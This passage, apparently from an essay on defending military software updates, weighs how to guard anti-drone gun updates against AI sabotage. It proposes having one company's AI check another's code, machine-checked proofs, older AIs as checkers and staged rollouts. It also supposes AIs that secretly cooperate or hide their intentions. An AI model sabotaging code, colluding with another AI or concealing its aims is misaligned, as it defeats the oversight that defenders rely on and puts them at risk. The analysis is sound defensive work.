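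Writing updates without a general AI would be slow. In the earlier example, defenders who refused the AI's help would wait an extra 81 days for a software countermeasure. They would be safer from sabotage, but the delay could easily do more harm than the sabotage they were trying to avoid.

Defenders could instead have one company's AI write the code and another company's AI check it. This works well unless the two AIs share a flaw or secretly cooperate. Machine-checked proofs can also rule out some kinds of sabotage, as long as people understand exactly what the proofs cover. An older, weaker AI might be a safer checker than the newest one because it would probably be worse at hiding its intentions, though it would miss more of the cleverest tricks.

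Defenders could also limit the damage by not updating every gun at once. If half the guns keep the old software until the new version has worked in combat, a sabotaged update can disable only the other half. Until then, the guns with the old software would do worse against new drones.
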